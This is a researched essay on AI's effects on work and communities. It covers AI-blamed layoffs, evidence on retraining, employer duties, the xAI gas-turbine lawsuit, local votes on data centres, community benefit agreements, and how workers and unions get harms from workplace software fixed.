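Critics accuse some firms of "AI washing", which means blaming AI for layoffs that have other causes. In January 2026 the consultancy Oxford Economics suspected firms of trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story" when the real reason was something like past over-hiring, according to Fortune (2026). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agrees that some AI washing happens, but expects the effect of AI on jobs to "begin to be palpable" over the next few years, Fortune reports.

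Amazon's layoffs show how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether AI caused job cuts. In June 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff that the company would need fewer people for some jobs because of AI. When Amazon cut 14,000 office jobs that October, many people concluded that AI was the reason. Jassy said the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least", and he may have been sincere both times.

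If firms blame AI to please investors, it isn't working very well. The Irish Times (2026) describes a Financial Times analysis in which fewer than half of job-cut announcements raised the share price the next day. Companies that cited AI did almost 10 percent worse than the Nasdaq index over the following 30 trading days. They may still be AI washing, since a company in trouble has the most reason to want a flattering explanation, and its shares may fall anyway.

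Firms seem to tell state officials and investors different things about AI's role in layoffs. New York's layoff notices include a box for employers to tick if AI or automation contributed. *Six Data Points That Prove AI Is Not Behind the 2025 Layoff*, on the blog of the software vendor SoftwareSeni, reports that none of 162 companies had ticked it. Either firms exaggerate AI's role to investors or they play it down to the state, where admitting it brings bad publicity and no benefit.

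National data haven't settled the matter. The Budget Lab at Yale University found that, from the release of ChatGPT to March 2026, people in jobs more exposed to AI had not stayed unemployed noticeably longer than others. The mix of occupations had not changed unusually fast either. Its director, Martha Gimbel, called the number of layoffs blamed on AI in 2025 "implausible" so soon after ChatGPT's release, as Human Resources Director's *US firms accused of ‘AI‑washing’ job cuts* reports. A survey by the National Bureau of Economic Research also found little effect so far, though the respondents expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7 percent over three years, according to Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it ‘AI Washing’?*

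These findings are evidence against claims of mass unemployment, but not against any particular employer's explanation for its layoffs. The 142,393 job cuts amount to less than 0.1 percent of American employment, so the national figures would barely change even if AI caused all of them.

Even an investigator with all of a firm's records might not find a single answer to how many layoffs AI caused. Suppose an insurer with 200 claims handlers loses a contract that brought in a fifth of its claims, and buys software that lets each handler deal with a third more claims. It now needs only 120 handlers, so it lays off 80 and cites AI. Without the software, it would have needed 160, so the software accounts for 40 layoffs. If it had bought the software but kept the contract, it would have needed 150, so the software accounts for 50. There is no reason to prefer either calculation, but on both of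 them the insurer is wrong to blame AI for all 80.

If a plan identified the work the software had taken over, people could at least check whether it had. Challenger's firm and the labour-data company Lightcast both recommend identifying that work, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026).

### Choice, inevitability and failure to adapt

Executives explain such layoffs in different ways. Marc Benioff of Salesforce said in 2025 that he had cut his support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads", which makes clear that he made the decision. Jim Farley of Ford predicted that AI would "replace literally half of all white-collar workers", as if employers had no say in it. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told an audience that people would lose their jobs to "someone who uses AI", which implies that workers should quickly learn to use it.

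If software lets rival insurers settle claims at half the cost, an insurer that keeps 200 handlers will lose customers and perhaps go bankrupt. It may therefore have no real choice about whether to use the software, but it still chooses how fast to cut, whom to retrain and what to pay the people who leave. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November 2026 that it planned to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. If 6 percent of a workforce quits or retires each year and the employer replaces nobody, the workforce shrinks by 22 percent in four years without a single layoff. But relying on departures delays the savings, and young people looking for a first job find no vacancies, though layoff counts will not include them.

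Failure to adapt is a fair explanation if a claims handler turned down the insurer's offer of paid training for a job it needed to fill, but a poor one if she had a few weeks' warning and nobody could tell her which skills would still be worth having. Retraining makes the individual worker responsible for adapting, and how much anyone can reasonably demand of her depends on how well retraining works.

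### What retraining can restore

When the economists Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan studied the cost of losing a long-held job, they found that experienced workers who left struggling Pennsylvania firms in the 1980s still earned about 25 percent less years later than they otherwise would have. In a 2005 study of displaced workers in Washington State, they estimated that a year of community college raised long-term earnings by about 9 percent for men and 13 percent for women. Technical and mathematical courses accounted for most of the gain.

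By these figures, a worker who earned $60,000 would drop to roughly $45,000. A year of college would bring her back to between $49,000 and $51,000, recovering about a third of the loss, and she needs money to live on while she studies.

Evaluations of American training programmes have produced conflicting results, partly because people who sign up for training differ from people who don't. A 2012 evaluation of Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme for workers displaced by imports, found that participants were still earning less than similar workers four years later. Benjamin Hyman made a better comparison by using the fact that some of the officials who decided whether a group of workers qualified were more lenient than others, so luck partly determined who got help. He found that workers who qualified earned about $50,000 more over ten years than workers who didn't, but by the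 end of that period their annual earnings were no higher.

The most encouraging results come from programmes that train people for specific industries where employers are hiring. In 2022, Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of these programmes and found earnings gains of 14 to 39 percent in the year after training. But the programmes screened applicants carefully and mostly served low-paid workers, so a well-paid 55-year-old claims handler who loses their job may benefit less.

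In 2025, Hyman and three other economists looked at AI specifically, using records of more than 1.6 million spells in federal job programmes between 2012 and 2023. Workers from occupations exposed to AI gained from training, though about 25 percent less than other workers. Those who aimed for jobs that use a lot of AI gained 29 percent less than those who trained more generally. Most of the records predate today's AI, and the study matched similar workers instead of assigning them at random. Still, it gives little support to advising all displaced workers to learn AI.

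Retraining is often worth paying for, but an employer that pays for it seldom makes up everything that laid-off workers lose.

### What an employer might owe

Most of the duties that people propose for employers already exist somewhere.

| **Duty** | **An existing version** | **Its main weakness** |
|---|---|---|
| **Notice** | Larger US employers must give 60 days' warning of a mass layoff | Provides no income after the job ends |
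| **Consultation** | EU employers must discuss ways to avoid collective redundancies with workers' representatives | The employer can still go ahead |
| **Severance** | New Jersey requires a week's pay for each year of service in a mass layoff | Most US states require nothing |
| **Retraining** | Some firms train staff for other jobs in the company | Useless if there are no other jobs |
| **Public fund** | US employers who lay off more people pay higher unemployment-insurance taxes | Caps limit what the heaviest users pay |

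Legislators have recently focused on disclosure. California's Senate Bill 951, signed on 30 September 2026, requires employers to disclose when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff. It does not change the 60-day notice period or the penalties, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. Giella counts three states with such disclosure rules. New York's legislature has also passed a bill that would require private employers to report how AI is affecting their workforce, but the governor had not signed it as of late August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

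There is a serious case against owing anything more. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that anyone who succeeds in an overcrowded profession gains from other people's disappointment, and that the losers have no right to be protected from it unless the winner used force, fraud or treachery. A restaurant that draws customers away from a worse one next door doesn't owe it compensation. The insurer's customers also gain from cheaper policies and faster payments, and they spend what they save on things that other workers make. If every firm had to compensate everyone it displaced, firms would be slower to improve and more reluctant to hire.

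But Mill was writing about competitors, and the claims handler worked for the insurer. She may have spent ten years learning procedures that no other company uses, and the software may have learned from her decisions. Her employer probably knew months before she did that she would lose her job, and telling her would have done the company little harm. These facts seem to entitle her to decent notice and some severance, though they don't entitle her to keep the job for life.

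Whether the insurer can afford to compensate the handlers depends on how long it keeps the savings. Suppose the software replaces 50 handlers who each earned $60,000 and costs $500,000 a year to run. The insurer saves $2.5 million a year. If the handlers each end up earning a quarter less, they lose a total of $750,000 a year. Six months' severance would cost $1.5 million, which the insurer would recover in about seven months. But once its rivals have bought similar software, competition will force prices down and policyholders will get most of the benefit. The insurer may then have little left to share, and a taxpayer-supported fund makes more sense because it collects from the people who gained. Young's model of shared responsibility also supports such a fund.

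These duties should apply to every mass layoff, not only those caused by AI. Otherwise a handler would have to argue about whether the software or the lost contract was to blame, much as workers who wanted Trade Adjustment Assistance first had to get the government to certify that trade had caused their job losses. Employers would also have a reason to stop mentioning AI. And a worker laid off because of a lost contract needs the money just as much as one replaced by software.

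### The turbines across the state line

People who live near a data centre may never have worked for its owner or used its products. The best-known dispute involves xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. In 2024 it opened a data centre called Colossus in south-west Memphis, Tennessee, and ran gas turbines there for electricity. Environmental lawyers counted 35 turbines from the air in 2025. None had an air permit until that July, when the county health department approved 15.

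xAI put the gas turbines for a second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2, just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI and a subsidiary in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which lets private groups enforce pollution rules in court. In its complaint, the NAACP says the companies installed turbines without permits between August and December 2025, and that there were at least 27 by April, as Stan (2026) reports in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*.

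The NAACP estimated that these turbines might release roughly 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides each year. By October, Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) put the plant's potential at more than 5,000 tons, plus more than 400 tons of fine particles and 47 tons of formaldehyde. Earthjustice represents the NAACP, and these figures are estimates of potential emissions, not measurements. The pollutants are well-known causes of asthma attacks and heart and lung disease, but nobody has yet shown in court how much illness this plant has caused.

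xAI's main defence is that it asked first. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that the turbines would be exempt from permits because they sat on trailers and would each stay for less than twelve months. On 30 October 2026 Judge Debra Brown ruled that the regulator's view didn't bind her and that the turbines were not "mobile sources". She refused to dismiss the case. As Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) points out, she has not decided whether xAI broke the law.

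The federal government has taken xAI's side. In June, the Justice Department backed the company's request to dismiss the lawsuit (Moon, 2026, *Justice Department backs xAI in NAACP lawsuit over data center pollution*). It later claimed the power to end the suit itself. Brown rejected that claim on 19 October but let the department join the case. By 24 October, the department had filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the department could end the suit (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

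The regulator's advice gives xAI a decent excuse for not having a permit. A company that asks an official whether it needs one and is told it doesn't is less to blame than a company that never asks, and a judge could reasonably consider that when setting a penalty. But the advice was only about the permit, and whether the trailers count as mobile makes no difference to the air the neighbours breathe. xAI knew that gas turbines pollute, and it could have fitted better controls or brought in fewer turbines until it had them.

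xAI has also told an appeals court that the American military relies on its Grok model for targeting, Bot Mutiny reports. If so, the whole country benefits from the data centre, which is a reason for the whole country to pay for cleaner turbines. It isn't much of a reason for Southaven to put up with dirty ones.

If the NAACP wins its lawsuit, the court can order pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million for one violation that lasted a year. But most of that money would go to the US Treasury, and residents who want compensation have to bring a different kind of claim. Some have filed a proposed class action over noise, accusing xAI and SpaceX of lowering home values and spoiling the suburb's "small-town charm", according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*. The companies say several of the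 claims rest on "flawed legal theories", as Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'* reports.

In 2025 Memphis's council set aside a quarter of the city's property tax from xAI for neighbourhoods within five miles of its site. Memphis residents have less say over the pollution that drifts in from Southaven, across the state line, because they can't vote for the Mississippi officials who decide on the permits.

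### Forty votes out of 41

The Memphis campaign helped to inspire opposition elsewhere, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026). On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided local measures on data centres. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that Ballotpedia, an election reference site, counted 41 measures and found that voters chose to restrict or oppose data centres in 40 of them.

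Many of the measures in the 40 places were milder than Mahoney suggests by writing that voters there banned construction or halted every planned project. Greenwood lists five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month pauses. Two measures in Illinois only expressed opposition. Others changed zoning rules or required a public vote on projects above a certain size.

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where 325 people voted against the measure and 105 for it. Applied Digital already had approval to build a data centre there, and the measure would only have required independent reviews, public hearings and written findings for large projects in future, so residents were not exactly voting for a data centre. The mayor said the requirements would burden a small city and affect other businesses. A supporter of the measure, Mike Swartz, said residents had been "blindsided" by how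 quickly the existing project went ahead. Other supporters blame a campaign against the measure for much of its defeat, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026).

Consent affects responsibility because people who accept a burden in return for something have less to complain about later, provided they knew what they were accepting. LeRoy (2026) reports in *‘Community Benefits’ from a Hyperscale Data Center are a Mighty Tall Order* that 25 of 31 Virginia communities with data centres had signed non-disclosure agreements. Residents who first hear of a project after the council has approved it have had little chance to consent.

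An open vote is better, but a majority can vote for the tax revenue and leave the few households next to the site to live with the noise. A "no" vote also does not prove that a data centre would have done harm. One local official told the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, that the national movement against data centres was "largely misinformed or uninformed". A ban may also send the project to a poorer town that feels less able to refuse.

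A town also can't avoid higher electricity prices by voting against a data centre. LeRoy cites an estimate that consumers in PJM, a power market covering 13 states, paid $4.2 billion more in 2024 for power plants and lines that data centres needed. PJM serves about 65 million people, so that is roughly $65 each, although businesses pay part of it. State regulators can put data centres in a separate class of customer and charge them for the extra capacity, which would protect people in towns that had no vote on the data centres.

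### What a community agreement buys

A community benefits agreement is a contract in which a developer promises payments, jobs or limits on nuisance to the place where it builds. Brookings' *Why community benefit agreements are necessary for data centers* (2026) recommends them as a way to answer residents' concerns and share the gains. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* compares ten agreements of this kind, including these four:

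| | **The developer promises** | **The developer gets** |
|---|---|---|
| **Lancaster, Pennsylvania** | $20 million for a community foundation and a clean-energy fund; no more than 20,000 gallons of water a day | No tax break in the agreement |
| **Frederick County, Maryland** | More than $110 million for schools, parks and other projects; noise of at most 55 decibels, where zoning would allow 70 | Frozen zoning rules during construction |
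| **Cedar Rapids, Iowa** | $18 million for a community fund | Tax rebates of about $529 million over 20 years |
| **El Paso, Texas** | $800 million of investment and 50 jobs | Tax breaks of about $110 million for the first phase |

Whether Cedar Rapids made a bad deal depends on whether the developer would have built there without the rebate. The city expects the project to generate up to $1 billion in property tax, which would leave about $470 million after the rebate. If the developer would otherwise have built somewhere else, the city is far better off. If it would have come anyway, the city gave up $529 million and got $18 million in return. Nobody outside the company knows what it would have done, and the company has a strong incentive to say it would have gone elsewhere.

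Jobs are a weak argument for most of these projects. El Paso's tax breaks for the first phase come to $2.2 million per promised job. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that none of the ten agreements has binding employment terms, but it also lists financial penalties in El Paso, St. Louis and Warrenton, Missouri, for developers that create too few jobs. Under the NAACP's *Community Benefits Agreement Template*, by comparison, at least 40 to 50 percent of jobs would go to local residents, with union-level wages.

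LeRoy, whose organisation co-published the first manual on these agreements, worries that developers will use them to make bad deals look generous. He wants states to end the tax breaks, forbid non-disclosure agreements and require 90 days' notice before any negotiation over benefits begins. Leaving negotiation until last seems right, because a town can't judge an offer of $18 million until it knows how much power and water the project will use and what the tax break is worth.

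A fair agreement does change what the developer owes. If residents knew that the fans would make 55 decibels of noise and accepted a new school in return, the developer has largely compensated them for that noise, but not for 65 decibels or for pollution that nobody mentioned. An agreement with one county also can't waive the claims of people in the next, just as an indemnity between two companies doesn't bind an injured worker.

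Somebody also has to enforce the promises. Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* (2026) describes these agreements as enforceable contracts, but normally only the parties can enforce a contract. The World Resources Institute's *Powering Progress* explains that some developers sign with a coalition of residents, unions and environmental groups, and others with the local government. A local government can bargain harder because it controls the zoning, but it may be reluctant to sue a company that provides a large part of its tax revenue. In Lancaster, the agreement provides for noise testing only when the city complains, which it may do only once every two years, so a resident who can't sleep has to persuade the city to complain for her.

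## What makes firms repair the harm

A town may need to press a developer for years to get what the developer promised in their agreement. Injured workers often face the same problem, because a firm can admit that its software hurt someone and then do very little to repair the harm.

If the warehouse accepted that its packing rate had injured the packer, it could respond in five ways.

- **Acknowledgement:** it says publicly that packers are getting hurt.
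- **Accepting responsibility:** it says that its own decision to raise the target was a cause.
- **Compensation:** it pays for her treatment and lost wages, directly or through an insurer.
- **Fixing or withdrawing the system:** it caps the target or switches the software off.
- **Wider change:** it changes its policy at every site, or legislators change the law for every warehouse.

A firm can apologize, pay compensation or make wider changes without doing the other two. Facebook paid its American moderators $52 million without admitting wrongdoing, and a warehouse could quietly lower its target without paying anyone. A packer who gets only an apology still has her bills to pay, and even if the firm compensates her, the next packer will face the same target unless the firm changes it. Wider changes can also fail to fix the problem. *What Comes After Harm?*, by Xiao, Zou and colleagues, gives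 the example of New York City's law on hiring software, which makes employers publish audit results but doesn't make them correct any bias the audits find.

### After 1,060 incidents

Xiao and colleagues counted how often each kind of response followed 1,060 incidents in the AIAAIC repository, a public collection that volunteers maintain. The entries date from before December 2024 and cover all kinds of AI harm, including deepfakes and car crashes, not just harms at work. One incident could lead to several responses.

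| **Response** | **Share of incidents** | **Who was most often behind it** |
|---|---|---|
| **Statement by whoever caused the harm** | 51% | AI companies |
| **Investigation** | 34% | Regulators |
| **Legal action** | 17% | People harmed |
| **Removal of content or product recall** | 11% | AI companies |
| **Fine, criminal charge or dismissal** | 11% | Regulators |
| **Redesign of the system** | 11% | AI companies |
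| **Public outcry** | 9% | General public |
| **Change in law or policy** | 7% | Regulators |
| **Compensation** | 6% | AI companies |
| **Permanent withdrawal** | 4% | AI companies |

The most common response, a public statement, also requires the least from firms. Xiao and colleagues classify these statements as acknowledgement, but some of them are denials. When critics accused the start-up Moodbeam of monitoring employees' emotions, it defended its product as a way to support people working remotely. The paper counts that defence in the same category as an apology. Some of the denials were presumably justified, but the 51 percent doesn't show how often firms admitted a harm, and no category shows how often they accepted responsibility for one.

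Regulators led 220 of the 357 investigations and imposed 101 of the 114 punishments. AI companies made 109 of the 112 redesigns, usually at their own discretion and with nobody outside checking the result. People who had been harmed took part mainly by suing. Xiao and colleagues write in their discussion that regulators and advocacy groups started legal action more often than the people harmed, but by their own figures the people harmed started 111 cases and regulators and advocacy groups started 67.

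The figures for rare responses are uncertain because a language model did most of the counting. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, the model identified the type of response correctly 87 percent of the time. Errors of that size matter little for a response found in half of all incidents, but they could badly distort the figure for compensation, which the model found in only 65 incidents. If 40 incidents had led to compensation, and the model identified 35 of them but wrongly reported compensation in 3 percent of all other incidents, its total would be 66, nearly half of them wrong. The count also misses some compensation, because confidential settlements rarely reach the press and many of the lawsuits were unfinished.

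### Which workers get a fix

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's 71 incidents are an earlier and much smaller set, but all involve harm to workers. The study counts a harm as fixed if the employer corrected the technology, stopped using it or compensated the worker, so a firm that paid one person is counted the same as a firm that changed the system for everybody.

The researchers answered three yes-or-no questions about the workers in each incident. Did the harm fall within their professional expertise? Did they have labour market power, meaning a licence, specialised education or above-average pay that made them hard to replace? Did they respond by complaining internally, going to the media, taking legal action or protesting together?

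They then used qualitative comparative analysis to look for combinations of conditions that tend to come before a result. The method groups incidents with the same answers and checks how many in each group ended in a fix. For example, if harms were usually fixed when the workers were hard to replace and responded, with or without expertise, the method drops expertise from that combination. It suits collections too small for ordinary statistics.

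For algorithmic management, the study puts the overall chance of a fix at 47 percent. Some combinations did much better.

| **Workers managed by an algorithm** | **Harms fixed** |
|---|---|
| **Hard to replace, and responded in any way** | 6 of 7 |
| **Expert and hard to replace, and complained internally** | 3 of 3 |
| **Not expert, and took legal action** | 7 of 9 |
| **Not expert, and protested together** | 2 of 3 |

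Nedzhvetskaya and Tan conclude that powerful workers can often get a harm fixed by complaining to their employer, while workers with less power have to rely on courts and regulators. This is plausible, but there are so few cases that one different outcome would reduce the first row from 86 percent to 71. The two "not expert" rows also include people with a good deal of power. Teachers in Houston are in one and the Stanford doctors who missed out on Covid vaccines are in the other, because the study did not treat the algorithms that harmed them as part of their expertise. Lawyers also prefer cases they expect to win, which would make legal action look more effective than it is.

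Even the share of harms that employers fixed is uncertain. The study's summary gives 26 percent, but its detailed results only make sense if employers fixed 33 of the 71 harms, or 46 percent.

The incidents come from press reports. A complaint that a manager quietly rejects seldom becomes news unless the worker then sues or protests, while a firm that solved a problem may be glad to talk about it. So the three successes out of three for internal complaints don't show that such complaints usually work. Journalists also rarely go back to check whether firms kept their promises. Starbucks promised to phase out schedules that had staff lock up late at night and reopen early the next morning, but later reporting found that it hadn't. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan sensibly counted a harm as unfixed when they found no evidence of a fix.

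Even without any response from workers, employers fixed many of the harms caused by software doing a person's job, probably because the public could see the mistakes. When an algorithm at the news site MSN illustrated an article with a photo of the wrong mixed-race person, the company had its own reasons to act. Harms such as a packer's sore back don't embarrass a company in front of its customers, so someone has to draw attention to them.

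### Strength in numbers

Houston teachers sued their school district through their union over secret software that scored them on their pupils' test results. A teacher could lose her job over a bad score. In 2017 a federal judge allowed part of the case to go to trial because teachers had no way to check their scores. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

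In *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2021) offer an explanation of when workers resort to collective action. Someone identifies a harm, managers decide whether it counts as one, and the firm responds. Managers may be reluctant to recognise a harm if doing so threatens a profitable product. The chapter examines 25 collective actions in the American AI industry, ten of which were protests against particular corporate contracts.

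The chapter's example from outside America is a case British Uber drivers brought in the Dutch courts in 2020. Drivers had complained to the company individually, without success. Together they could present more than a thousand dismissals over two years. A manager can easily treat one dismissed driver as a cheat with a grievance, but a thousand similar complaints are a good reason to examine the software. They don't prove the software was wrong, since the drivers could all have cheated, and the Amsterdam court still had to look at individual dismissals.

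### The warehouse on Staten Island

Workers at JFK8, an Amazon warehouse in New York City that employs about 6,000 people, voted in 2022 to join the Amazon Labor Union, making it the company's first unionised site in the United States. Open Society Foundations describes one member, Wajdy Bzezi, whose hand kept hitting a metal shelf as he grabbed items. One morning in 2024 he couldn't open the hand. He was off work for nearly a year and a half and lost two apartments. He is now back at work, lifting heavy plastic totes, and says Amazon has refused him shorter shifts.

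The union helped pass two state laws. The first, from 2022, regulates quotas much as California's does. The second was due to take effect in June 2025, according to QNS (2024). It requires large warehouse operators to have safety experts assess the risk of injury, and to carry out their recommendations. It also requires ergonomic training, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Amazon warehouses at forefront of worker safety legal push* (2025). The second law goes further than New York City's law on hiring software, because employers have to act on what the experts find. But the governor soon agreed to loosen the definition of an expert, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Offers Model on Amazon Warehouse Safety if Law Survives* (2025).

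Workers say Amazon has sidestepped the first law and ignored the second. On 6 October 2026 a coalition of labour and community groups wrote to the state's Department of Labor demanding an investigation, according to the Teamsters' *Coalition Demands New York Department of Labor Investigate Amazon Safety Violations* (2026). Open Society Foundations reports that the department opened one in early November. Neither source is independent, since the Amazon Labor Union is now part of the Teamsters and Open Society Foundations supports the union's campaign. The investigation therefore needs confirmation from the department.

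If the department is investigating, that helps the workers, because state officials can demand records that Amazon doesn't have to show an injured picker. But the workers have not yet obtained any of the five forms of repair. The union's recording secretary, Sultana Hossain, told Open Society Foundations that "the investigation is just a start." The officials may find no violation, and a finding might not survive an appeal, as happened in Washington State.

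The federal safety agency has obtained more definite changes. Its December 2024 settlement with Amazon lists measures at various sites, including adjustable workstations, redesigned packing stations and job rotation. To check on this fourth form of repair, the US Department of Labor won the right to inspect the sites where it had cited hazards, and to see documents and question witnesses there. But the agreement lasts only two years and is due to expire this month, and it pays nothing to people who were already hurt.

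Organising at Amazon has been slow and expensive. Workers at JFK8 still had no contract three years after their vote, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2025), which is hostile to both Amazon and the Teamsters' leaders. Fortune's *Amazon NYC warehouse targeted by Teamsters as strike expands* (2024) reports that the JFK8 workers joined a wider strike in December 2024. In September 2026, workers at Amazon's largest American warehouse, in Riverside, California, walked out for a day over what the Teamsters (2026) called illegal retaliation against people seeking safer conditions. Strikers normally lose their pay, which is a serious loss for someone like Bzezi, who returned to work because he needed the money.

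Amazon has also won in court. New York had amended its labour law to let a state board handle some private-sector union disputes that the federal labour board had left unresolved. In November 2025 a federal judge blocked the amendment at Amazon's request, holding that federal law probably overrides it, according to the US Chamber of Commerce (2025), which supported Amazon in the case.

The Teamsters did better the following June, when a judge ruled that Amazon broke federal law by refusing to recognise a union and ordered it to bargain (Dent, 2026, *Amazon ordered to bargain with Teamsters*). But an order to bargain doesn't oblige an employer to agree to anything. American law requires both sides to negotiate in good faith, and if they reach a genuine deadlock, the employer can usually impose its final offer.

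### Putting AI in the contract

Some unions have managed to get limits on AI into their contracts. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, went on strike against major video game companies in July 2024, largely because performers feared that the companies would use recordings of their voices and movements to make digital replicas of them. The strike lasted almost eleven months. In July 2025 members approved a new agreement with about 95 percent of the vote. Its main terms on AI are:

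- A company must tell a performer how it intends to use a digital replica and get the performer's consent.
- It must pay at least a negotiated minimum for using the replica.
- The minimum is seven and a half times the basic rate if the replica generates speech in real time, as a chatbot inside a game does.
- Performers can suspend their consent to new material during a strike, so a company can't keep production going with copies of the people on the picket line.

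These terms deal with compensation before the harm happens, so the performer doesn't have to prove a loss afterwards. They don't ban replicas, and a beginner who badly needs the work may not feel free to refuse. They also bind only the companies that have signed them.

Film and television writers won a different kind of protection after a 148-day strike in 2023. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan note that the writers' contract restricts using AI to produce source material or edit a human writer's script, and also restricts crediting AI as a writer. Writers and actors can be hard to replace, at least for now, whereas a warehouse can train a new packer in days, so packers might not win similar terms by striking for as long.

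Less glamorous workers have some protection of this kind. The Teamsters' contract with the delivery company UPS has for years barred it from firing a driver based on location data alone, unless the driver was dishonest. A similar clause might help a picker whom software flags as idle while she waits for a broken machine. It would help less for someone like Kurt Kromm, the electrician accused of stealing a cookie, because theft would count as dishonesty.

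Employers object that bargaining over every new tool delays useful ones. Port operators on the American east coast made this argument in their 2024 negotiations with dockworkers, saying that semi-automated cranes let a port handle more cargo on the same land and that the extra cargo had created more work for union members. Economists also worry that firms will invest less if they expect a union to claim much of the gain. In a 2003 review of the research, Naercio Menezes-Filho and John Van Reenen found that unions in North America were usually associated with lower spending on research and development, but that studies in Europe showed no such consistent pattern. That suggests the effect depends on how the two sides bargain, though the research is much older than today's AI.

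Delay can hurt workers. If the hoists in the earlier example would prevent 15 back injuries a year, four months of negotiation over them would mean five more injured packers. But the same delay over the software that raised the target for heavy goods would have given packers time to point out that it had been tested only on light parcels. A contract could let the firm install safety equipment at once but require it to bargain first over software that sets the pace of work or triggers discipline. The two sides would still argue about tools that do both, such as a camera that warns a packer about a bad lift and also reports it to her manager. They could agree to turn on the warnings immediately and leave the reports off until they settle who may see them.
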